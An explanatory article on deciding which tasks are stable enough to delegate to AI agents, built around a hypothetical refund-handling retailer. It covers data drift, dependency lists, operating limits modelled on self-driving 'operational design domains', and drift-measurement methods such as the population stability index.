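# Deciding which tasks are stable enough to hand to AI agents

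## What it means for a task to be stable

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, with limited human direction. Organizations use agents to answer customers, update records, write software and move money. An organization normally tests an agent before handing it a task, but each test is done with the customers, rules and software of the time. An organization that hands over the task is therefore relying on those conditions to last. They last for years on some tasks and change within a week on others, and the difference often has little to do with how capable the agent is.

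A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, about 333 a day. Last month an agent read each request, looked up the order and proposed to pay or refuse, and staff checked every proposal. The agent was wrong 3% of the time. An ordinary error costs the retailer $60, so without checks those 300 errors would have cost $18,000. Checking costs $4 a case, or $40,000 for the month, and we assume for simplicity that it catches every error. The retailer therefore wants the agent to act alone on most requests and pass only 5%, about 17 a day, to staff, who can review 50 a day. This plan relies on last month's 3% error rate, which may not hold next month.

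A *stable task* is one whose environment changes slowly enough that an agent's past performance still predicts its next results. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects whether its actions succeed: inputs, rules, tools, and other people and systems. Whether a task is stable enough depends on how often the agent is retested. A task whose rules change once a year is stable enough for a retailer that retests its agent every month, but not for one that tested it only once.

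| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers | Electronics make up a growing share of returns |
| Volatility | How large, frequent and hard to foresee the changes in an environment are | The returns policy changes often and without notice |
| Operating limits | The written, checkable conditions under which an agent may act alone; for vehicles, the "operational design domain" | Domestic orders only, under the current policy |
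| Autonomy level | How much an agent may do before a person must approve, review or take over | The agent proposes a payment, or makes it |
| Abstention | An agent's explicit decision not to act on a case, by refusing, asking or passing it to a person | The agent sends a confusing request to staff |
| Coverage | The share of cases on which the agent acts and does not abstain | 95% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate | Of the decisions marked "90% sure", nine in ten are right |
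| Incident | An event in which an agent's action caused harm; a near miss is one that somebody catches before the harm | A wrong payment goes out; in a near miss, staff stop it |

### Four ways next month can differ

Research on data streams defines drift exactly. Let x be the features of a case and y its right answer. Drift has occurred if P(x, y), the probability of each combination of case and right answer, differs between two points in time. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) follows this usual convention. The mix of cases, P(x), can change while P(y | x), the probability of each answer for a given case, stays the same. For example, more people might return headphones and fewer return shoes, while the right answer to any given request doesn't change. Drift is more troublesome when P(y | x) changes, because a request identical to last month's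 then deserves a different answer. Detecting this kind of drift typically takes labeled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, which means cases for which somebody has established the right answer. To get those labels, the retailer would have to keep paying for some of the work it hopes to hand to an agent.

Some apparent changes in a task are due to chance. If every request has an independent 3% chance of error, 333 requests a day will produce 10 errors on average, and between 4 and 16 on most days. A single day with 15 errors is therefore weak evidence that the task has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count such one-off deviations as drift, and a task that varies only in this way is stable in the sense used here. The retailer can estimate how many errors to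 expect in a month, even though it can't predict the number on a particular day.

In gradual drift, the pattern itself changes slowly. Suppose the agent errs on 2% of clothing requests and 6% of electronics requests, and three requests in four concern clothing, which gives the overall 3%. If electronics grow to half of all requests over a year, the error rate rises to 4%, even though the agent is no worse at either category and no rule has changed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the early stages are easy to miss because the first few cases of a new pattern look like noise. Some patterns also come back after an absence, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists as recurrent drift. For a retailer, returns after Christmas are an example, and a full year of evidence would include them but a single month from June would not.

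An abrupt change is easier to notice, but it can do far more damage before anyone notices it. Suppose the retailer cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, and one request in ten arrives between day 31 and day 60. The agent, still working from the old policy, pays them all. That is 1,000 wrong payments a month, plus 270 ordinary errors on the remaining 9,000 requests. The error rate immediately rises from 3% to 12.7%, and the monthly cost from $18,000 to $76,200. A policy change can also introduce a factor that never mattered before. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a new tax that affects demand for a product, when previously only the price did. For the retailer, the new factor might be a rule that goods bought with a discount code can't be returned.

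The best-known real case is probably Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related doctor visits from search queries. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) describes how Google's engineers built it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 and 2008. Swine flu then arrived out of season in the spring of 2009, and the system underestimated visits for months. The engineers increased the number of variables from 45 to about 160, but the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. From 2007 to 2015, a rule that simply repeated the latest week's figure had an average error of 9%, compared with 20% for Google's system. An abrupt change explains the 2009 failure very well. It explains the long run of overestimates less well, since a poorly built model would also explain them. Still, the simple rule did better by ignoring older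 data, which would be surprising if the pattern of visits were stable.

Finally, people change their behavior because of the agent. Suppose it approves small claims for lost parcels without asking for proof. Once somebody notices and tells others, these claims multiply. Last month's 10,000 requests could not have shown this, because nobody had yet worked out how the agent decides. Honest customers also adapt, by learning which wording gets a refund. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* classifies fraud as incremental drift, citing payment fraudsters who moved from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots, and fraud may look the same as other incremental drift on a chart of monthly error rates. But fraudsters send more of whatever the agent handles badly, whereas customers don't buy more headphones because an agent handles headphones badly. A larger sample of ordinary past requests won't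 help much against fraud of this kind.

### Difficulty, reversibility and consistency

A task's stability is different from its difficulty. Chess and Go are very hard, but Gigerenzer uses them as examples of stable, well-defined problems, where complex algorithms have done best. It is easy to tell a customer how long the return window is, but if the window has changed since last season, an agent using the old policy will get it wrong every time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists complexity and uncertainty as separate characteristics of a delegated task. Its "uncertainty" is broader than instability, because it covers ambiguity about the environment, the inputs and the chance of success. A hand of poker and a policy due for revision would both score high on it, although only the policy is unstable.

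Reversibility, also on the list, concerns what happens after an error. A user can delete a drafted reply but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Reversibility matters a great deal in deciding how far to trust an agent, but it doesn't help predict how often the agent will err. A stable task can be a bad candidate for handover solely because its errors are hard to undo. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) treats irreversible or high-stakes actions as a reason to reject an agent, however many other criteria the task meets.

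The agent itself can also be unstable. Language models produce their output partly at random, so the same agent can pay a refund on one run and refuse it on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the absence of this problem consistency and measures it by repeating a task under identical conditions. It counts the ability to cope with altered conditions separately, as robustness, and leaves adversarial attacks out of its scope. The distinction is useful here because a perfectly consistent agent that still applies the old return window after it shrinks will make the same wrong payment every time.

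A vendor may replace the model inside the agent while the customers, the rules and the software stay the same. Last month's 3% was then measured on a different agent. Arora and colleagues say that an agentic system is not stable if its model, tools, prompts or policies change. By the definition above, the *task* is still stable, but the old evidence no longer applies, so the retailer has to watch for changes in both the task and the agent.

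### Older versions of the question

Psychologists have also asked when experience justifies trusting a person's next judgment. Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the flaws in expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders with excellent intuition, expected to disagree but mostly didn't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions. The environment must have "high validity", meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, with practice and good feedback. A veteran fire commander's hunch deserves weight because a burning building gives signs before it collapses, while a veteran trader's hunch about an individual stock deserves very little because there are almost no signs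 of where its price will go.

A task can have high validity and still involve a lot of uncertainty. Poker does, because skilled players can reliably identify the better bets even though many of those bets lose. Formulas can work with even weaker regularities. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat clinicians in 63, did about equally well in 65 and lost in 8. They attribute this to formulas applying weak cues the same way every time, which people do not do. Noise is therefore not a major obstacle to automation, as long as the underlying pattern lasts. Their requirements for using an algorithm include a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete, and they want people to keep monitoring both the algorithm and its environment.

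They also observe that expertise is uneven. Auditors who are expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable may do much less well with signs of fraud. A refund agent could be uneven in the same way, and a single figure of 3% would hide it. The analogy is limited, since an agent does not build up its skill over years of feedback in one job. But the condition about validity concerns the environment, so it applies whether a person or an agent makes the judgment.

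In 2001 Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from *wicked* ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked one was an early twentieth-century physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) separates the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A manager who picks staff with a test that used to work, unaware that the local university has since lowered its admission standards, is in a wicked environment. So is a manager whose chosen candidates do well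 because they get the best mentors.

The refund agent can run into both of these mismatches, and into a third that Hogarth and colleagues describe, in which people never see some of the outcomes. Once staff stop checking every case, the retailer will hear from customers whom the agent wrongly refused but not from those it wrongly paid, so complaints could fall while losses rise. A changing environment can still be kind, though, if the person can learn from past experience how it changes, as with the seasons.

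*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) listed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. The seventh was that the thing being learned should not change rapidly compared with the rate at which new training data arrives. Spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new email comes in faster than spam evolves. Some of the other conditions have aged badly. The paper advised against tasks that need long chains of reasoning or background knowledge the computer lacks, and people now build agents for such work. The condition about change has held up better because it concerns whether past evidence applies to future cases, and a more capable model does not fix that. For a deployed agent, though, the rate of change should be compared with how often somebody checks results and updates the agent. The retailer gets 333 new requests a day, but its agent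 does not necessarily learn from any of them.

### Variety is not change

Before AI agents, companies automated office work with robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to click, copy and type as a clerk would. The literature reviewed in *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) recommends it for processes that are standardized, run in a stable environment and need little exception handling. This advice has changed little since. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) still lists process stability among the recurring criteria for choosing processes, along with volume, standardization and structured input.

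The advice on agents is the opposite. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends them for workflows that have resisted automation: those that involve nuanced judgment and exceptions, unwieldy rules, or a lot of free text. Refund approval is one of its examples. Arora and colleagues likewise look for open-ended tasks and unstructured material. A reader who compares the two sets of advice could easily conclude that, with agents, tasks no longer need to be stable.

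AI agents have removed the need for a task to be uniform, but uniformity is different from stability. Customers can report a missing parcel in hundreds of ways, and a rule that looks for set phrases will miss most of them, while an agent will not. Last month's test is good evidence that the agent can handle this variety, because the 10,000 requests in it were that varied. But none of them came from after the next policy change. When the return window shrinks, a customer can send a message identical to one from last month, and the right answer changes from yes to no. A test set from a single month cannot show how the agent will handle that change, however varied the requests are.

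The older literature already blurred variety and change. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (Wellmann, Stierle and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 papers and found that 20 mention standardization, which means few variants of a process. Eight mention maturity, which includes how often the process changes, and four mention the stability of the underlying systems. These counts don't measure importance. But the paper then proposes to assess maturity partly by counting process variants, which measures variety rather than change. In the newer advice, none of OpenAI's three criteria concerns the speed of change, and the one about rules that are costly to update could even steer people toward volatile tasks, since rules that change often are expensive to maintain. Arora and colleagues do address change, in a policy for versions and regression tests, but that comes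 after the decision to build an agent and is not among their six criteria for making it.

An agent can, however, handle some changes far better than a fixed rule can. It can read a new policy and apply it the same afternoon, and it can deal with a product it has never seen if the request describes it. This works when the change is visible in the request or someone adds it to the agent's instructions. It fails when nobody passes on a new policy, or when a fraudulent claim looks honest. A claim for a torn seam under a five-year-old policy and a claim for a lost parcel in the week that fraudsters discover the agent will arrive in the same queue, in equally messy prose, and the agent may read both without difficulty. Last month's 3% is decent evidence about the seam claim, but it is poor evidence about the parcel claim because it predates the fraud.

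## Writing down the task's limits and what can change

The seam claim and the parcel claim are both refund requests, but they involve two kinds of work. A retailer asking whether refunds are a stable task will therefore get a more useful answer if it first splits the task into steps. The refund agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, decides, and then pays or refuses. Reading the message depends mainly on how customers write, checking the claim on the policy, and paying on the payment system. A change can ruin one of these steps without affecting the others, and the retailer may need to take back only that step.

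How finely to split a job is a judgment call. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, a guide for office workers, recommends splitting because the steps of a job differ in risk, ambiguity and the judgment they need, but it doesn't say when to stop. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing the job until somebody can verify the result of each piece. That rule works well here, because if nobody can tell whether a step went right, nobody will notice when the conditions behind it change. The retailer can verify an order lookup by comparing order numbers, but it often can't verify whether a customer told the truth about a lost parcel, and splitting the task further wouldn't change that.

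### The dependency list

For each step, the retailer lists whatever has to stay the same for last month's results to hold. The best entries are statements that could turn out to be false, such as "the order system returns the date of delivery" rather than just "the order system." *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), a paper on the reusable procedures that agents store, calls these assumptions environment contracts. It points out that an alert for every change in a system produces false alarms, because most changes don't affect a given procedure. For example, refunds work as before if the order system gains a field for gift messages. The paper also notes that aggressive filtering misses some changes that do affect the procedure.

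Each entry also lists who can change it, how often it has changed, and whether they give notice. Here is an invented example for the refund agent.

| Heading | What the agent relies on | Who can change it | Changes in the past year | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Requests resemble last month's | Customers | Gradual, with a jump after Christmas | None, but the season is predictable |
| Rules | Customers have 60 days to return goods | The retailer's policy team | Four | None to the agent's owner |
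| Tools and interfaces | The order system returns the date of delivery | The IT department | Six | Release notes, for larger changes |
| Other parties | The carrier records lost parcels correctly | The carrier; fraudsters can exploit its gaps | Unknown | None |
| The AI model | The model is the version that the retailer tested | The vendor | Two | An email for major versions |

"Unknown" is an important entry because a retailer that writes "none" when nobody remembers a change will treat the carrier's records as its most reliable dependency.

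The rules are the easiest to deal with because the people who change them work for the retailer. When the return window shrank from 60 days to 30 in the earlier example, monthly losses rose by $58,200, or about $1,940 a day. If the policy team tells the agent's owner two weeks late, the delay costs about $27,000, which an email beforehand could have prevented at almost no cost.

Tools change in ways that are harder to see. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies the effects of renaming a parameter, leaving an outdated example in a description, or adding more tools to the agent's list. These edits seem harmless because the original tools keep working as before. Software that repaired the agent's calls raised the accuracy of one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 58% to 80.5% on one benchmark and from 71.7% to 81.3% on another. The researchers made the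 edits themselves, so these figures show how sensitive a model can be but not how often real developers cause the problem.

An agent's tools can change without notice even when everyone follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard that agents often use to communicate with their tools. As *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) explains, the agent's software and the tool agree on a protocol version when they connect, but this doesn't identify the tool's release. A developer can therefore replace a tool without changing its name, even after someone has approved an action and before the tool carries it out.

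Other parties may have a reason to keep quiet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' reusable skills, notes that an attacker can manipulate the conditions around an agent without altering the agent itself. For example, a fraudster who learns that one carrier rarely records deliveries can choose that carrier.

A product name is not enough to identify the AI model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of the conditions under which a financial firm can rely on an agent. Each record applies to a particular deployment, specified by the model and its version, the software around it, its tools and access rights, where it runs, who is accountable for it, and the date. Arora and colleagues want a team to retest both the agent's accuracy and when it asks for help after a model upgrade. A new model could make fewer mistakes overall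 and still cost the retailer more if it stopped passing confusing requests to staff.

### What the published screening schemes cover

Several published schemes help organizations choose tasks to automate. For robotic process automation, *Where could RPA work for your business* (2018), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives eight criteria, and Wellmann and colleagues give thirteen. For AI, Microsoft gives four criteria, and Tomašev and colleagues give eleven task characteristics. Arora and colleagues offer the Agency Justification Record, a form that a team completes before it commits to building an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance, lists risk factors, and its latest version expands the list.

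| Scheme | Main criteria | Where change comes in |
|---|---|---|
| ICAEW | Standard, rule-based, frequent manual work with structured data | "Process stability" is one of the eight |
| Wellmann and colleagues | Much the same, plus duration, urgency and staffing | Few changes to the process; stable systems |
| Microsoft | Repeatability, impact, error detectability, time sensitivity | Only in advice that people should lead "ambiguous or evolving work" |
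| Arora and colleagues | Open-ended steps, unstructured material, actions across systems, checkable progress, bounded risk, a measurable advantage over simpler tools | In a separate policy, after the decision to build |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality, subjectivity | Partly under uncertainty; also in a list of events that call for a new decision |
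| IMDA | Tolerance for error, sensitive data, external systems, scope and reversibility of actions, autonomy, complexity, outside providers | Who maintains external systems, but not how often they change |

Only the two RPA schemes explicitly include stability, and an unstable task can still pass them. Wellmann and colleagues suggest measuring a system's stability by counting its software and hardware exceptions, but there may be none if the order system starts returning the dispatch date instead of the delivery date. They also count the use of several systems in a task's favor, provided the systems run stably, because people are slow at copying data between systems. Of the 21 papers they reviewed, 17 mention the use of several systems. But each added system is another thing that can change. If each system has a 10% chance of changing in a given month, independently of the others, the chance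 of at least one change is 19% for a task that uses two systems and 41% for a task that uses five.

A task can be repeatable in Microsoft's sense without being stable. A returns check, for example, follows the same pattern every day until the policy changes. Microsoft has less need to ask about change because its guide calls for a person to review nearly everything an agent produces, but the retailer wants to drop that review for 95% of requests.

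One worked example in Arora and colleagues is an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. It meets all six criteria, although it depends on patient records, pharmacy data, insurers' portals and outpatient booking systems, any of which could change. The team must set a measurable target in advance, such as a 20% reduction in discharge delays over 90 patient episodes. That is a good test of whether the agent works, but it covers only the weeks in which those 90 patients were discharged.

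A reasonable defense of these schemes is that an organization can deal with change after launch. IMDA covers monitoring and change management elsewhere in its framework. Tomašev and colleagues list events that should prompt a new decision mid-task, such as a changed specification, an outage at an outside service or a jump in the cost of computing. For some tasks this is probably enough. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent now handles 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and another 30% with an engineer's approval, while people handle the remaining 10%. None of the three questions concerns change, but a reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks, and Dayos considers everything the agent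 does alone reversible.

The retailer can't rely on this as much, because it rarely recovers money it pays to a fraudster. It also has more bargaining power before launch, because a payment company is more likely to promise notice of changes while it still hopes to win the contract.

### Operating limits for vehicles

Once the retailer knows what can change, it can write the agent's operating limits. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering society's vocabulary for automated driving, defines the equivalent term for self-driving vehicles, "operational design domain", as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system. One of its examples allows only controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Another allows only a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All the conditions in each example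 must hold at once. A system without such limits is Level 5, the top of SAE's scale, and must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

Tight limits can make a hard task easy. SAE International observes that driverless airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. Their builders removed most of what could change, which left a task simple enough for the technology of the time.

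When the conditions no longer hold, the fallback is either for a person to take over or for the vehicle to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, because a system that drives well may still be unable to stop safely by itself. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who can't demonstrate enough safety within the conditions may have to narrow them.

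The conditions also need some tolerance. In one of SAE's examples, a highway system requires visible lane lines but can get through a short faded stretch by using its map and following the car ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Without that tolerance, the driver would have to take over at every worn patch of paint. A vehicle can still drive badly inside a precisely stated domain, and J3016 explicitly imposes no requirements.

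### A policy change has no sensor

Much of this carries over to office work. Hsu and colleagues make the operational design domain one of the four parts of their record, along with the agent's autonomy level, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. In finance, the domain includes the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. For example, an agent for market research should refuse to act on margin calls, and a tester can check this by asking it to act on one. *Position* (2026), a paper on safe deployment of agents, adds that limits can concern permission as well as ability. A hospital robot may be physically able to cross a crowded corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. Most limits in an office also concern permission.

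Stopping is also usually easier in an office than on the road. An undecided refund can normally wait until tomorrow, but a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard.

Detection is much harder for the retailer's agent. A vehicle's cameras can pick up fog and faded lane lines, but a new returns policy is in a document on somebody else's computer, and the day's 333 requests may contain no sign of it. The agent has no sensor for policy changes, so the retailer has to build another way to detect them.

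The retailer could forbid the policy team to publish a new policy until the agent's owner has signed off, which works as long as people remember. Software could also compare the published policy's version number with the one used in the retailer's test, and block payments if they differ. This doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it misses a change that a manager announces in a meeting and nobody writes into the document.

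An expiry date can catch some of the changes that get past both. Hsu and colleagues give each claim about an agent a limited period of validity, along with a list of changes that end it early. They also mention the stricter option of revoking the claim automatically after a set number of days unless someone reasserts it. If a change is equally likely on any day and every renewal catches it, it goes unnoticed for half the renewal period on average. At $1,940 a day, the shorter return window would cost the retailer about $29,100 with monthly renewal and about $6,800 with weekly renewal. The retailer saves that money only if the person renewing the permission calls the policy team, and it is very easy to click "renew" without calling.

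### The refund agent's operating limits

| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The order is domestic | Software reads the delivery address on each request | The request goes to staff |
| A lost-parcel claim matches the carrier's record | Software compares the claim with the tracking data | The request goes to staff |
| The published policy is the version in the agent's test | Software compares version numbers before each payment; the policy team announces changes in advance | Staff take the requests that the change affects; if nobody knows which, payments wait |
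| The order system gives correct answers | Every hour, software looks up ten orders whose details are known | Software retries for ten minutes, then payments wait |
| The model, instructions and tools are the ones that the retailer tested | Software compares their versions every morning | Payments wait until the owner restores or retests them |
| No more than 50 requests a day go to staff | Software counts them | Further requests wait, and the owner gets an alert |
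| The owner has renewed these limits in the past week | Software checks the date | Payments wait |

The conditions on addresses and lost parcels fail for one request at a time. Together with unclear messages, these failures usually send 17 requests a day to staff. A policy change affects many more. The shorter return window affects one request in ten, or about 33 a day. Added to the usual 17, these bring the total to the 50 that staff can review in a day, so a busy day would create a backlog.

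A fault in the order system affects all 333 requests. Sending them to staff would add 283 to the queue every day, and staff would see the same faulty records. Payments therefore wait during such a fault until a fuller fallback procedure takes over.

### Where written limits fail

A condition that the customer is honest will never stop a payment, because nobody can check it. The carrier's record is a mediocre proxy for honesty. Relying on it sends honest customers to staff when a thief has taken the parcel from their doorstep, and misses fraudsters who chose a carrier with poor records. But software can check the record, and doing so will sometimes stop a payment that should not go out.

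Even a checkable condition may be written down but not enforced. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose login also lets it write. They would label each entry in their record by its source: a measurement, the running system's settings, a document, a named person's statement, or no source. A retailer that labeled its own table this way might find that much of it is based on what someone said.

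A limit can also be so broad that it excludes nothing, like "refund requests from customers". Hsu and colleagues see this problem in the platforms on which bank employees build their own agents. They write that a single record for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything", so they propose that the platform's record should only cap what any agent on it can do. The retailer can test its limits by counting how many of last month's 10,000 requests each one would have sent to staff. A count of zero is acceptable for the condition on policy versions, because it matters only when the policy changes. But a condition that is supposed to sort individual requests is probably useless if it would have sent none of them to staff.

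Limits can also be too narrow. Suppose the retailer excluded all electronics, which make up a quarter of requests in the earlier example and have a 6% error rate. Staff would have to review 83 requests a day, but they can review only 50. The retailer would also lose money, because a review costs $4, while errors cost an average of $3.60 per electronics request (6% of $60).

Some dependencies are not listed until they fail. In December 2025 a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes request a confirmation before they proceed, and so many did this at once that the requests backed up. Some of the delayed cars added to the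 congestion, and Waymo paused the service. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but it depended on how quickly the confirmations came back, which became a problem only when thousands of signals were dark on the same day. The refund agent depends on its staff queue in much the same way, so the queue needs its own entry on the dependency list.

Other dependencies break without anyone noticing. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which software requests data from a service. Eleven of them returned a plausible but wrong result, with no error message, for at least one request containing a small mistake such as a misnamed filter. At the retailer, a search for one customer's orders might ignore the customer's name and return everyone's orders. The hourly lookup of ten known orders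 would probably catch that, but it could easily miss a fault that affects only gift orders if none of the ten is a gift.

Detecting the fault is also not enough to prevent wrong answers. In the same paper's experiments, agents that were warned about a suspect result often gave a number anyway, and 70.1% of their answers were wrong. When a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2%.

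## Measuring how fast the environment changes

The retailer's dependency list shows that customers' requests change gradually and that the returns policy changed four times last year, but not how much such changes would hurt the agent. Old records can help estimate this before any handover. Suppose the retailer has kept three years of refund requests, each with its date, the customer's stated reason and the staff's decision. These records cover changes in customers, products and policies, even though no agent worked on the requests.

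The mix of requests, the right answers to them, and the frequency of each outcome can all change, and each needs its own measurement. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of how image and text models age, includes the usual names for these three kinds of change.

| What changes | Usual name | Refund example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | Covariate shift | More returns of electronics | Compare the requests from two periods |
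| The frequency of each outcome, P(y) | Label shift | More requests deserve a refusal | Compare the share of refusals |
| The right answer for a given input, P(y given x) | Concept drift | An order from 45 days ago no longer qualifies | Decide old requests again under today's rules |

The mix of requests and the share that deserve a refusal often change together. If more people lie about lost parcels, for example, both will change.

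Of these measurements, only deciding old requests again costs much. The retailer could take 300 requests from a year ago, hide the original decisions and ask staff to decide them under today's policy. Some answers will differ from the originals only because two people judge the same torn seam differently, so staff should also decide another 300 requests from that time under the old policy. If 13% of answers differ in the first group and 3% in the second, the new policy has probably changed the right answer for about one request in ten. At $4 each, the 600 reviews cost $2,400.

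### The population stability index

Banks have a long history of monitoring inputs, partly because their outcomes arrive so late. Nobody can score a model that predicts default within a year until the loans are a year old, but a bank can see today's mix of borrowers today. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. For each category, let q be its share in the reference period and p its share now. Then

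PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A category that hasn't changed adds zero, and one that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount. Suppose the reasons for refund requests shift like this:

| Reason | Before | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.054 |
| Changed mind | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Faulty goods | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.084 |

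The index is about 0.14. By custom, a value below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may require the bank to rebuild its model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call these thresholds arbitrary. They trace the thresholds and the index's name to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, although the statistician Harold Jeffreys had introduced the underlying formula in the 1940s. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the thresholds without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

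Sample size strongly affects the index. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a population with ten equal categories that never changed. With 50 cases, the index still reached 0.25 in about 24% of simulations, while with 500 it practically never did. When they simulated a real shift, with a true index of 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of simulations with 50 cases but in only 0.03% with 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh, since under Lewis's bands an index of 0.1 warrants an investigation, not a rebuild. With 10,000 requests and three categories, chance alone typically produces an index of around 0.0002, so the retailer's 0.14 reflects a real change.

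Whether the change is harmful is another matter. Here are the two changes from the earlier examples, along with a new one in which fraudsters double the number of lost-parcel claims and the agent pays all the extra ones:

| Change | PSI | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics grow from 25% to 50% of requests | 0.27 | $6,000 |
| Lost-parcel claims grow from 2% to 4% of requests | 0.014 | About $12,000 |
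| The return window shrinks from 60 days to 30 | 0 | $58,200 |

The index ranks these changes in exactly the wrong order. It is zero for the shorter return window because customers send the same requests for the same reasons on the day after the change as they did before. Every p equals its q, so each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Measuring more inputs wouldn't help, since none of them has changed.

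The index can miss gradual drift if the retailer compares each month only with the month before. If electronics' share grows by two percentage points a month, each comparison gives an index of about 0.002, which is too small for anyone to investigate, even though the share grows by 24 points over a year. Comparing every month with the same reference period avoids this. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the index also becomes infinite when a category appears in only one of the two periods, which would happen if the retailer added a new reason to its refund form.

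Potgieter and colleagues propose that an organization first decide how large a shift in any one category it can tolerate, then test whether the actual shift exceeds it. The retailer can work out its tolerance in dollars. At the earlier error rates for clothing and electronics, a shift of five percentage points from clothing to electronics adds 0.2 points to the overall error rate, or $1,200 a month. If the retailer can tolerate that, it doesn't need an alarm for smaller shifts. This calculation assumes that the error rate within each category stays the same, which would not be true after a policy change.

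### Can a classifier tell old records from new?

A refund request contains a reason, a price, a product, a customer history and several sentences of text. A two-sample test checks whether two batches of such records could plausibly have come from the same source. The simplest approach is to test one variable at a time. For prices, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two batches. For categories, a chi-squared test compares the counts with those expected if nothing had changed.

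Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split the old and new records in half, trained the classifier on the first halves and tested it on the second. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. Suppose the retailer tests its classifier on 1,000 old and 1,000 new requests, and it is right 53% of the time. If nothing had changed, a result this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a variant in which the classifier compares an older record with a newer one and predicts which is newer.

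The retailer has to remove dates and order numbers first, because otherwise the classifier will be right nearly every time and the retailer will learn nothing. Even then, the classifier might rely on something trivial, like a new greeting in the web form, so it helps to look at the requests it most confidently labels as new. *Failing Loudly* suggests finding the right answers for these requests and checking how often the existing model gets them wrong, as a rough test of whether the shift is harmful. Staff could review 50 of them for $200. The error rate would not represent the whole month, since the sample deliberately contains the oddest requests, but the review might show the retailer what kinds of problems to expect.

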